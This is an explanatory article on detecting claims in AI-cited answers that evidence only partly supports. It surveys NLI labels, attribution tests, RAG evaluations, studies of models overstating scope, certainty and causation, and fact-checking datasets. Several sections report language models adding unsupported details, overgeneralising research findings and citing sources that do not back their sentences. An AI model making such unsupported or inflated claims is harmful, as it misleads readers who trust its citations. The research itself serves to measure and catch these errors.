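# Detecting claims that are plausible and on-topic but only partly backed by evidence

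## What partial support is

A claim is partially supported when the evidence establishes some of what it says and leaves the rest open. Here, a claim is a checkable statement, usually one sentence of an answer, and the evidence is the text to check it against, such as a web page or a quotation. Partial support matters most for AI systems that answer questions in prose and cite sources for their sentences, because a reader who sees a citation may assume it supports the whole sentence.

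Take an invented source on a diabetes drug:

> In a 12-week trial of 80 adults with type 2 diabetes, drug X lowered fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL against placebo.

A user asks an AI system about the drug. The system cites this source and answers:

> Drug X lowers fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes and reduces heart attacks.

The glucose figure comes from the trial, but the source doesn't report whether the drug prevents heart attacks. Few readers would question the added claim about heart attacks, since diabetes raises the risk of heart disease and some diabetes drugs do lower that risk. An addition like this, which goes beyond the evidence without contradicting it, is an overreach.

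Four versions of the answer show how support can change while the subject stays the same.

| Claim | Support from the source | Inference label |
|---|---|---|
| In a 12-week trial, drug X lowered fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL against placebo in adults with type 2 diabetes. | Full | Entailment |
| Drug X lowers fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes and reduces heart attacks. | Partial | Neutral |
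| Drug X reduces heart attacks in adults with type 2 diabetes. | None | Neutral |
| In the trial, drug X did not lower fasting glucose against placebo. | None: the source contradicts it | Contradiction |

A claim is fully supported when the evidence establishes everything in it, and unsupported when the evidence establishes none of it, even if the subject is closely related. The claim that is only about heart attacks involves the same drug, disease and kind of patient as the source, but the source establishes none of it.

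Even the glucose claim in the partly supported answer can be challenged. The source reports one short, placebo-controlled trial with 80 people, and the answer presents the result as a general property of the drug. Many readers would accept that in conversation, but a drug regulator wouldn't. Generalising from a single trial is one of several kinds of overreach, and it is subtler than adding a claim about heart attacks.

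### Entailment and "according to the source"

The labels in the last column of the table come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails or contradicts another, the hypothesis. If it does neither, the label is neutral. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, described the three labels to crowd workers in plain words. The workers saw only the caption of a photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample caption that might be true was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

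The original caption supports the running in that sample, but not the dogs' youth or the stick. The sample is therefore partly supported, but its neutral label does not show this, because a caption that shared nothing with the original and could still be true of the photo would get the same label. The label comes from research on inference rather than citation checking, and it puts the second and third claims about drug X in the same class.

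Entailment in NLI is also looser than in logic, where the hypothesis has to be true in every situation in which the premise is. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints the guidelines of the early entailment challenges, a series of shared tests for language systems. Annotators were to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain, and to assume common knowledge, such as that a company's chief executive is one of its employees. But if a reader could not infer every part of the hypothesis from the text, they were to mark it as not entailed. By that rule, the whole sentence about drug X is not entailed, because the part about heart attacks is unsupported.

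*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test for machine-written text that is also all-or-nothing. Attribution is the relation between a generated statement and an identified source that is meant to support it. A statement *s*, read as of a time *t*, is attributable to a set of source passages *P* if and only if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. In the running example, no careful reader of the source could affirm "According to the source, drug X reduces heart attacks".

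The definition includes the time *t* because a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" can be false one year and true the next. The statement also has to stand on its own. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until someone works out from the conversation who he was and when. The spelled-out version, which Rashkin and colleagues call an explicature, is that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. Their sample source fully supports this statement because it gives his date of birth, in February 1943, and the album's release, in November 1968, though it never gives his age at the release. Full support can therefore depend on arithmetic, which a detector that only matches words does not perform.

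In their study, annotators first decided whether they could understand the output without seeing the source. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information. In one training example, a response dates the opening of the New York subway to late 1904, but the document gives only the year. The instructions label the response "not fully attributable" because of the word "late". A response with no support gets the same label. The yes-or-no question kept a hard task manageable, and the researchers acknowledged that some uses would need a finer measure.

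### What goes under the middle label

Later schemes add a label between yes and no, but they disagree about what belongs there. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a shared evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference, has the plainest version. Support is full if the cited passage backs all of the information in a sentence and partial if it backs only some of it. The definition of no support combines two conditions, that the passage is completely irrelevant and that it supports no part of the sentence. A passage about drug X and glucose, cited for a sentence about heart attacks, meets only the second. In the prompt for the study's language-model judge (a general language model told to give the verdict), the only test is whether the citation supports any part of the statement. That wording is better because it also covers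 on-topic passages that support no part of the sentence, which are the difficult cases.

Papers differ in how they classify contradicted claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which checked medical answers against quotations from clinical guidelines, gave them a separate, fourth verdict. *InsightRAG* (2026), which describes a system that writes scientific surveys, labels a claim "unsupported" whether the cited paper contradicts it or simply does not back it, and counts overstatement as partial support.

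*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking peer reviewers' claims about a manuscript, uses the middle label when the manuscript supports only a qualified or incomplete version of a claim. In its example, a reviewer writes that a method outperforms all baselines, but the paper shows it outperforming most. This differs from adding a claim about heart attacks to the findings of a glucose trial, because the paper's results contradict the word "all". On its own, the heart attack claim would be labeled "not determined", which means that evidence is missing and nothing contradicts the claim.

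*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) has annotators score a claim from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported). *Peerify*'s example would get a negative score. Scores between 0 and 1 mean partial support and require that no part of the claim is likely to be false, which fits the drug X answer well. The instructions describe a score of 0 as a claim equally likely to be true or false, but a source that never mentions heart attacks provides no basis for estimating the odds that a claim about them is true. Comparing the share of "partially supported" claims in two studies is therefore unsafe without first checking how each classified contradiction and missing evidence.

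### Support and truth

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If a later trial with thousands of patients found that drug X does prevent heart attacks, the answer would be true, but the 12-week trial would support it no better than before. If someone had mistyped the glucose result in the source and the real fall was 5 mg/dL, a sentence that repeated the 15 would be fully supported but false. Rashkin and colleagues therefore told annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that to a separate task.

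Correct answers without full support are common in practice. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reported on 1,609 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 91% answered the question correctly. The cited text supported every claim in 630 of these correct summaries (39% of the total), but the other 842 contained at least one claim it didn't fully support. Oumi, which sells tools for building detectors, used its own for the study. It compared each summary only with the text fragments that Google's links pointed to, so the rest of a page may have held some of the missing evidence. "Correct" covered only the answer to the question, so some of the extra claims may be false.

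The opposite case, a false claim with a source behind it, is easy to produce. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes publishing a post on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within a day, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the post's claims. A detector that compared their answers with the post would have found them supported.

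A good source does not guarantee a faithful answer. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a question about the year in which the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google's summary linked to the institution's website, which lists him, but included the false claim that there was no record of his induction. Because the source contradicted the claim, a detector can catch the error without background knowledge of the subject.

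### From question to verdict

Most answers with citations come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a collection for passages relevant to the question, puts the best ones in a language model's prompt, and instructs the model to write an answer with a citation after each statement. In the evaluation Thakur and colleagues describe, the collection held about 113 million passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, cut from web pages. Each sentence could cite up to 20 passages.

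In this procedure, the model can draw on what it learned in training as well as on the passages, and it can mix the two within a sentence. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that a hub repeats everything it hears, whereas a switch is a more intelligent device that can direct traffic. The cited source supports the part about the hub. The part about the switch came from the model's memory and no retrieved source supports it, but the citation comes right after it, at the end of the sentence. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) points out that a passage can also support a claim the model wrote from memory, so finding support for a claim does not show where the claim came from.

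A detector is any automatic method that decides how far evidence supports a claim. It runs after the answer is written, and may run before the user sees it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a service that responds in under half a second, fast enough for a chatbot to call on every reply. Researchers may also run a detector later, on thousands of stored answers. In both cases, detection has five steps.

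1. Choose the unit. Google's service treats each sentence as one claim and skips sentences such as "Here is what I found." Other detectors split a sentence into sub-claims, which would separate drug X's effect on glucose from its effect on heart attacks.
2. Find the evidence. This may be the full text of a cited paper, one passage or a short quotation, and the choice can decide the verdict. Zhang and colleagues had models back every medical claim with word-for-word quotes. The quotes from Claude Opus 5 fully supported 37.1% of its claims. When the researchers searched the guideline sections that the model had read for better quotes, the figure rose to 85.1%. For many claims, then, the missing evidence was in front of the model, which had quoted too little of it.
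3. Compare the claim with the evidence. The comparison may fall to a model trained for NLI or to a language-model judge. The judge should go by the evidence alone; the prompt in *InsightRAG* forbids outside knowledge and any inference from a paper's title.
4. Give a verdict. This is a label or a number, often with a threshold. Google's service returns no citation for the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about the film *Titanic*, although the evidence names Winslet as one of its stars. A claim with partial support counts as ungrounded.
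5. Aggregate the verdicts into a score for the answer or the system. Thakur and colleagues count full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. *InsightRAG* adds fully and partially supported claims together in a single "supported" rate.

How the last step scores partial support can affect the result more than all the earlier steps. The one-sentence answer about drug X scores 0 if only full support counts, 0.5 if partial support gets half credit, and 1 if partial support is enough. Real results can change almost as much. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 scores 37.1% under the strict measure and 97.7% under a lenient one, which counts every claim that its quotes support at least in part.

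## How a claim goes beyond its source

Zhang and colleagues counted cases in medical answers of four kinds of claim that go beyond their source. The answer about drug X is an unsupported addition, because it added an effect that its source never mentions. The other three kinds overstate a finding that is in the source. Scope inflation applies the finding to more people, strength inflation states it more firmly, and causal upgrade turns an association into a cause.

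The table gives a shortened example of each. The aspirin example is theirs. The weight example comes from *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which compares research papers with news stories and tweets about them. The examples on diet and on diabetes in pregnancy come from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025).

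| Kind of overreach | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | Tell her that low-dose aspirin (81 mg/day) can reduce the risk of preeclampsia. | Tell her about 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation, to lower her risk of preeclampsia. |
| Wider scope | Fathers' conversations about weight correlate with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. | Parents who talk to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. |
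| Greater strength | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease. | Patients with heart disease should consider the Mediterranean diet as a preferred option. |
| Association stated as cause | In women who had diabetes in pregnancy, each further healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. | For these women, every additional healthy choice lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes. |

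Zhang and colleagues separate added details from the other kinds by asking whether the quoted source makes the point at all. The aspirin quote gives no starting week, so the week is an addition. A claim counts as scope inflation only if the quote names a narrower group, and as a causal upgrade only if the quote reports an association. If the quote names no group, a claim about everyone is also an addition.

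A claim can be too strong in what it recommends, as when "may consider" becomes "should", or in how certain it sounds, as when a "possibly" is dropped. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. A report named the lung disease COPD as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A language model's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD, which could lead a clinician to treat the patient for COPD too early.

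One sentence can overreach in several ways. The news version of the weight study widens fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and turns a correlation into a cause. But its "could" is less certain than the paper, which stated the correlation plainly. Peters and Chin-Yee list the pregnancy example under changes of tense, because "was associated" became "lowers", but the change from association to cause matters more to a woman deciding how to live.

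### Fourteen models and 222 clinical questions

For *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues used four American guidelines, which cover heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model wrote three questions from each of 74 subsections: one asking for a fact, one about an invented patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. Fourteen models then answered all 222 questions. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short word-for-word quote attached to each claim. The researchers call this close to a best case, since the guidelines contain an answer to every question.

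Each claim then went through a series of checks, which the researchers call a funnel:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checks whether the claim has a citation.
3. The program looks for the quote in the cited section. It tolerates differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle, but no rewording.
4. A language-model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads the question, the claim and the quote, and decides whether the quote supports the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicts it. The judge may use the question to work out who "she" is, but not as evidence.

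The results for six of the models show where claims drop out. All percentages are shares of the model's claims.

| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has a word-for-word quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
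| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Many of the weakest models' claims fail early because they leave out citations or misquote. Claude Opus 5 made no quoting errors, but most of its claims still failed at the last step, partly because long sentences contain more to support. The quotes fully supported 28.1% of its claims of 35 words or more, against 59.3% of those under 25 words. But GPT-5.4 did better at every length, with 72.1% for the longer group and 81.0% for the shorter. The figure for Opus also varies between runs, and two repeats of the experiment gave 43.4% and 43.2%.

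Across the fourteen models, 7,049 claims had at least one accurate quote. The judge rated 3,902 of them fully supported, 3,145 partly supported or unsupported, and only two contradicted by a quote. A detector that looked only for contradictions would therefore have missed nearly every claim that lacked full support.

To test the judge, two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.85 between the two researchers, and 0.86 and 0.81 between each of them and the judge. Whenever a researcher and the judge disagreed, the judge had given the lower verdict. Of the 30 claims it labelled partly supported, one researcher labelled four as fully supported and the other labelled five. This is probably because the judge was instructed to choose the lower verdict when uncertain. The true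 rates of full support may therefore be slightly higher than the table shows.

The judge also classified the overreach in each of the 3,145 claims that fell short. Of these, 2,725 (87%) added details, 293 overstated the strength of the source's statement, 115 overstated its scope and 12 upgraded it to a causal one. Many of the added details are specific, like the starting week for aspirin. In another example, the model GLM-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins and said the drugs can cut LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. Its quote mentioned both drugs and described the reduction as "high-intensity", but did not include the doses or the percentage.

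### Too much claimed or too little quoted

The aspirin quote doesn't specify when treatment should start. That information may be in the guideline's next sentence, or it may be missing from the guideline entirely. A judge given only the quote has to return "partially supported" either way, so it can't distinguish a claim that goes beyond the guideline from a quote that is too short.

Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with the search that raised Claude Opus 5's score to 85.1%. The search covered only claims that were partly supported and had an added detail. A language model had to copy out passages from the guideline that together supported the whole claim, and a program confirmed that the guideline contained them. The search found such passages for 316 of Opus's 345 claims of this kind.

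The 85.1% is probably too high. The program checked that the passages existed, but no person or second judge checked that they supported the claim. On the other hand, the search skipped claims that overstated strength, scope or cause, and a firmer sentence elsewhere in the guideline might have justified some of those.

The instruction to give a "SHORT" quote also contributed to the gap. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, quotes became about a quarter longer, and the share of Opus's claims that their quotes fully supported rose to only 54.0%.

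Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, distinguish response failure from citation failure. In a response failure, no combination of the source documents given to the model supports the response, so citing different ones would not help. In a citation failure, the source documents support the response, but the ones the model cites do not.

One example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The answer "1960" is a response failure. The answer "28 March 2004" is correct, but it is a citation failure if the model doesn't cite the document about the capital, because a reader then can't confirm that the coup took place in the right city.

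To measure citation failure separately, Buchmann and Gurevych used questions with known answers and known evidence, and scored a model's citations only where its answer was right. When a single document was enough, all but the smallest of the 18 models nearly always cited it. On a set of questions that needed two to four documents, even the best model, GPT-5.2, cited only 87% of the necessary ones on average. Most models cited too few, and they tended to leave out documents that the answer depends on but that don't contain its wording, like the one about the capital. Excluding wrong answers raised Qwen3-32B's score from 62.5% to 76.1%, so some of its apparent citation failures were due to wrong answers.

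Under this distinction, 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 claims with an added detail appear to be citation failures. The other 29 may be response failures, though the search may have missed some evidence. The distinction doesn't fit perfectly, because Buchmann and Gurevych worked with short answers that are either right or wrong, whereas a clinical sentence can make several points. One point may have support that the model failed to quote, while another has none.

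Quoting a better passage fixes a citation failure, but a response failure requires changing the claim. A detector therefore has to look for support beyond the cited passage before anyone deletes a detail as unsupported.

A claim could also match a paper's abstract but overstate what the paper as a whole concludes. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study covered one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher.

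### Scope, certainty and cause in reports of research

Research papers leave more room to overstate scope and cause than guidelines do, because they report what happened to a particular group of people, mice or cells, while guidelines mostly tell clinicians what to do. People overstated research findings long before language models existed. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the research papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did, although they expected many papers to contain exaggerations of their own.

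For causal claims they used a scale of increasingly strong wordings. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" are higher, and the flat statement that wine increases the risk is at the top. The differences matter because a correlation between wine and a disease could mean that wine causes the disease, that the disease leads people to drink more, or that something else causes both.

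Of the press releases about correlational studies, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper. Of those about studies in animals, cells or simulations, 36% applied the results to humans more than the paper did, and 40% of the releases in the analysis of advice gave more direct or explicit advice than the paper. When a press release overstated cause, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that causal overstatement in press releases later became less common.

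Peters and Chin-Yee asked whether language models do the same. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. In both the originals and the summaries, they looked for three forms of broad conclusion:

- Generics, which describe a whole category without saying how many of its members they apply to, as in "parental warmth is protective".
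- Findings in the present tense, which reach beyond the people in the study.
- Recommendations for action.

A summary overgeneralised if it contained a broad conclusion and the original had none. One original concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

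When simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 71% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, DeepSeek in 29% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. Asking for summaries without inaccuracies made most models worse. DeepSeek's rate rose to 67% and ChatGPT-4o's to 61%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 8%. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with human-written summaries of the same papers in the journal digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. However, experts write the digest for other experts, and the gap might have been smaller if the human summaries had come from a university press office.

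The researchers suspect that training rewards confident, widely applicable answers, but did not test this. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points to another possible cause. It found that two leading models may read a generic sentence in a paper more broadly than its authors intended, and so may summarize it too broadly.

The newest of these models dates from early 2025. Belem and colleagues tested later models, but measured changes in certainty rather than scope. They asked models to rewrite single sentences from research papers as news, and a language-model judge compared the certainty of the two versions. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 32% of the sentences and lowered that of 24%. GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% and lowered it in 31%, so newer models don't all tend to overstate. Across five smaller models, an explicit instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases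 roughly equally common, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still changed in certainty.

### Why added details are easier to count

A reader can check for an added detail, such as a dose or a starting week, by looking for it in the source. A change in scope or strength is harder to check because the point itself is in the source, and the reader has to compare the claim's wording with the source's. For example, whether "should be considered" is stronger than "supporting the use of" is a matter of judgement.

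People often disagree about such comparisons. Wührl and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in the relevant fields to label 800 pairs of findings, and agreement between the annotators (kappa) was only about 0.2 for each of causality, certainty and generality. Belem and colleagues report similar agreement on certainty, 0.25 on a related measure. Zhang and colleagues reached a much higher 0.85 on whether a quote supports a claim, but that figure is for two researchers who designed the study together, and they should agree more often than hired annotators.

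Strict rules can help coders judge a claim's scope and strength consistently. Agreement between coders reached a kappa of 0.88 in the press-release study by Sumner and colleagues, where each set of texts took three to four hours to code, and between 0.79 and 0.95 in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, where coders relied on features of wording such as tense. But such rules don't always track how misleading a change is. In one summary, the finding that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats became the statement that it "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense counts as an overgeneralisation, but many readers wouldn't object to it. Changing "fathers were" to "parents were" is more misleading, even though the tense stays the same.

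Language-model judges are also less consistent on scope and strength. Zhang and colleagues had two more judges assess the same claims.

| Judge | Added detail | Strength | Scope | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2,725 | 293 | 115 | 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,925 | 196 | 166 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3,689 | 216 | 71 | 11 |

All three judges found mostly added details, but GPT-5 mini found more than twice as many cases of inflated scope as Grok 4.3 did. The human check covered only how far a quote supported a claim, so it's unclear which judge more accurately identifies the ways claims go beyond their sources.

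The definitions also raise the count of additions, because a short quote often leaves out the population, and a claim that is too broad then counts as an added detail. Another rule lowers it by counting a sentence that both adds a detail and overstates a point only as an overstatement. Causal upgrades were probably very rare because a guideline that says what to prescribe gives a model few associations to turn into causes. Observational studies offer many more, and the errors in answers that draw on them are hard to catch automatically. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) tested software that compares press releases with abstracts and found direct causal claims the most difficult category, particularly when one text said that something causes an effect and the other only that it might.

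## Inference datasets and the neutral label

Software that compares a claim with its evidence usually learns from examples, and natural language inference (NLI) datasets supply many of them. Researchers built the first large NLI datasets to test how well computers understand sentences. Others then used the trained models to check answers and summaries, as Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) point out in *WICE*. These datasets have three labels, and a claim that goes beyond its evidence gets the one called "neutral" in NLI and "not enough info" in much of fact-checking. What a detector learns about such claims therefore depends on which pairs of claims and evidence have that label.

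### SNLI and MultiNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is the dataset of photo captions described earlier. Bowman and colleagues collected 570,152 pairs from about 2,500 crowd workers. Each worker wrote one caption per label, so each label covers about a third of the pairs.

Earlier datasets had trouble with sentence pairs that might or might not describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat, but otherwise the pair is neutral. Always assuming a single event would make a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict one about somebody's lunch. SNLI reduced this problem by using photo captions. Both sentences in a pair describe the same photo, so workers could usually assume that "the dog" was the same dog in each.

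A detector that compares answers with web pages can't assume that both are about the same thing. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports labels for 1,143 pairs of claims and evidence sentences in the *RefNLI* benchmark. Of these, 905 were neutral, 66 were contradictions and 37 were entailments. The other 135 were ambiguous because the right label depended on whether the two sentences were about the same thing.

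*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method beyond captions. Its dataset, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report. The 387 workers again wrote one sentence per label, and their prompts varied slightly by kind of text.

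Here are three neutral pairs, the first from SNLI and the others, slightly shortened, from MultiNLI.

| Premise | Neutral hypothesis | What the premise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | The laughter and the cats |
| As children tend their gardens, they have a new appreciation of the land. | All of the children love working in their gardens. | Whether they love it, and whether all of them do |
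| 8 million in relief in the form of emergency housing. | The 8 million dollars for emergency housing was still not enough. | Whether the money was enough |

Each hypothesis keeps something from its premise and adds to it, much as the answer about drug X added heart attacks to a glucose result. This is to be expected, because a worker asked to write something that might be true of a photo starts from the caption and invents a detail. Bowman and colleagues also told workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions. Such reuse would have produced more unrelated pairs.

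Inference datasets give the neutral label to both a partly supported claim and an unrelated sentence, because neutral covers every pair of texts related by neither entailment nor contradiction. A model trained on these labels therefore gets no signal for distinguishing a claim with one unsupported detail from a claim with no support at all. Kamoi and colleagues make the same criticism, and their dataset has a separate label for partial support.

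People also apply the neutral label least consistently. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of their pairs. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Workers had instructions to use the caption "and what you know about the world", and people differ in what they know and in how much they rely on it when the caption leaves something out.

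### "Not enough info" in FEVER

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 185,445 claims for fact-checking against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of popular pages, then altered the claims, for example by negating them, swapping one name for another or making them more specific. In a second round, annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", and recorded the sentences that supported or refuted it. The training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted claims and 35,639 labelled "not enough info".

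The annotators had to judge cautiously and without using their own knowledge. For example, the guidelines label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" when the evidence is a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships.

An NLI "neutral" label describes a claim and one particular text, but FEVER annotators chose "not enough info" when nothing in Wikipedia would settle the claim. Those claims come with no passage, so a classifier that takes a claim and a passage as input can't train on them. Thorne and colleagues therefore supplied passages in two ways. The first method took a sentence from the page closest in wording to the claim, and the second took a random sentence from all of Wikipedia. For the claim about Shakira, the first would probably pick a sentence about Shakira, while the second might pick one about an unrelated subject.

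They tried both kinds of training with a neural network that matches words and phrases between the claim and the evidence. When given the annotators' evidence for supported and refuted claims, the version trained on random sentences was right 88.0% of the time, against 80.8% for the version trained on nearest pages. When the system had to find its own evidence, the version trained on nearest pages did better, scoring 32.6% against 23.5% when an answer counted as right only if its evidence was right too. The version trained on random sentences often labelled a claim supported or refuted when its search had found a related sentence that neither supported nor refuted it. A simpler classifier scored about 19% on the same measure with either kind of training.

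The likely reason is that random sentences make the "not enough info" class too easy to identify. In training, every supported or refuted claim comes with a passage on its own subject, while every "not enough info" claim comes with a passage on another subject. A model can therefore label nearly all the "not enough info" claims correctly by topic alone, without checking whether the passage establishes the claim. This shortcut fails when a search engine supplies the passages, because it returns on-topic ones for almost every claim. Similar shortcuts appear in the discussion of topical overlap.

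Training on SNLI's captions did not prepare a model well for FEVER. Thorne and colleagues tested a model already trained on SNLI, and it labelled 38.5% of FEVER's claims correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

*On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (Suntwal, Paul and colleagues, 2019) splits FEVER's "not enough info" label in two. The researchers wanted to test FEVER-trained models on the Fake News Challenge, a dataset with separate labels for articles that discuss a claim without taking a side and articles unrelated to it. They relabelled FEVER's nearest-page examples "discuss" and its random ones "unrelated". To match the other dataset's proportions, they made 83% of the examples "unrelated" and 17% "discuss". With this mix, an overall score for "not enough info" mostly reflects the unrelated examples, which are easier.

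### Random evidence against near misses

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) measured the effect directly in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. They trained the same model, DeBERTa, several times on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and paper abstracts, changing only the evidence for the "not enough info" claims. The evidence was a fixed placeholder in one version, a random passage in another, and a near miss in a third, meaning a passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it.

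For the main test, two annotators had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim and still insufficient. The test has just 54 examples, but the differences are large:

- The model trained on placeholders recognised none of the 54 as insufficient. It gave the correct label an average probability of 1.3%, so it wasn't even unsure.
- The model trained on random passages recognised about 22%, and most of its errors were claims it called supported.
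- Near misses raised the figure to somewhere between 59% and 79%.
- A mixture of all five kinds of evidence in the study reached 91.5%.

The placeholder version was perfect, and the random version nearly perfect, on evidence similar to their training data. Anyone who tested them only on such evidence would have concluded that they could detect missing support.

Near misses are harder to produce than random passages because someone has to check that each passage doesn't settle the claim. Of 250 candidates that the researchers chose automatically, annotators rejected about 11%, including some where the passage did settle the claim. Training on passages that settle the claim would teach a detector to reject good evidence.

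### Deleting part of the evidence

Another way to get related but insufficient evidence is to start with a passage that supports or refutes a claim and take something out. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, did this with three datasets. They used FEVER, HoVer (whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and VitaminC (which pairs claims with versions of a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit). The test had four steps:

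1. They trained three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on each dataset and kept only the test claims that all three got right with the full evidence.
2. A program deleted either a whole sentence or a phrase that the grammar of the sentence doesn't need. The phrases were prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and modifiers of five kinds: nouns, adjectives, adverbs, numbers and dates.
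3. The models labelled the claim again with what was left. A model that noticed a gap would change its answer to "not enough info", or to "not supported" in HoVer, which has only two labels.
4. Three crowd workers judged whether the remaining text was still enough, without using outside knowledge. Some deletions do no harm, because the missing words were irrelevant or the same information appears elsewhere in the passage.

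The workers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers collected 1,000 cases for each of the three possible patterns of model answers.

| Models' answer after the deletion | Cases | Cases that people judged insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All three find the evidence sufficient | 1,000 | 430 |
| The models disagree | 1,000 | 823 |
| All three find it insufficient | 1,000 | 972 |

The three models were almost always right when they all rejected the evidence, but wrong 43% of the time when they all accepted it. A warning from these models therefore deserves more trust than an approval. The 43% isn't the miss rate for deletions in general, because the researchers chose equal numbers for each row.

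Deleting a whole sentence removed something the claim needed more often than deleting a phrase did. In the first row of the table, this happened in 275 of the 400 cases with a deleted sentence and 155 of the 600 with a deleted phrase. The models did worst on HoVer's claims, probably because they had trouble combining facts from several sentences and so didn't notice when one was missing.

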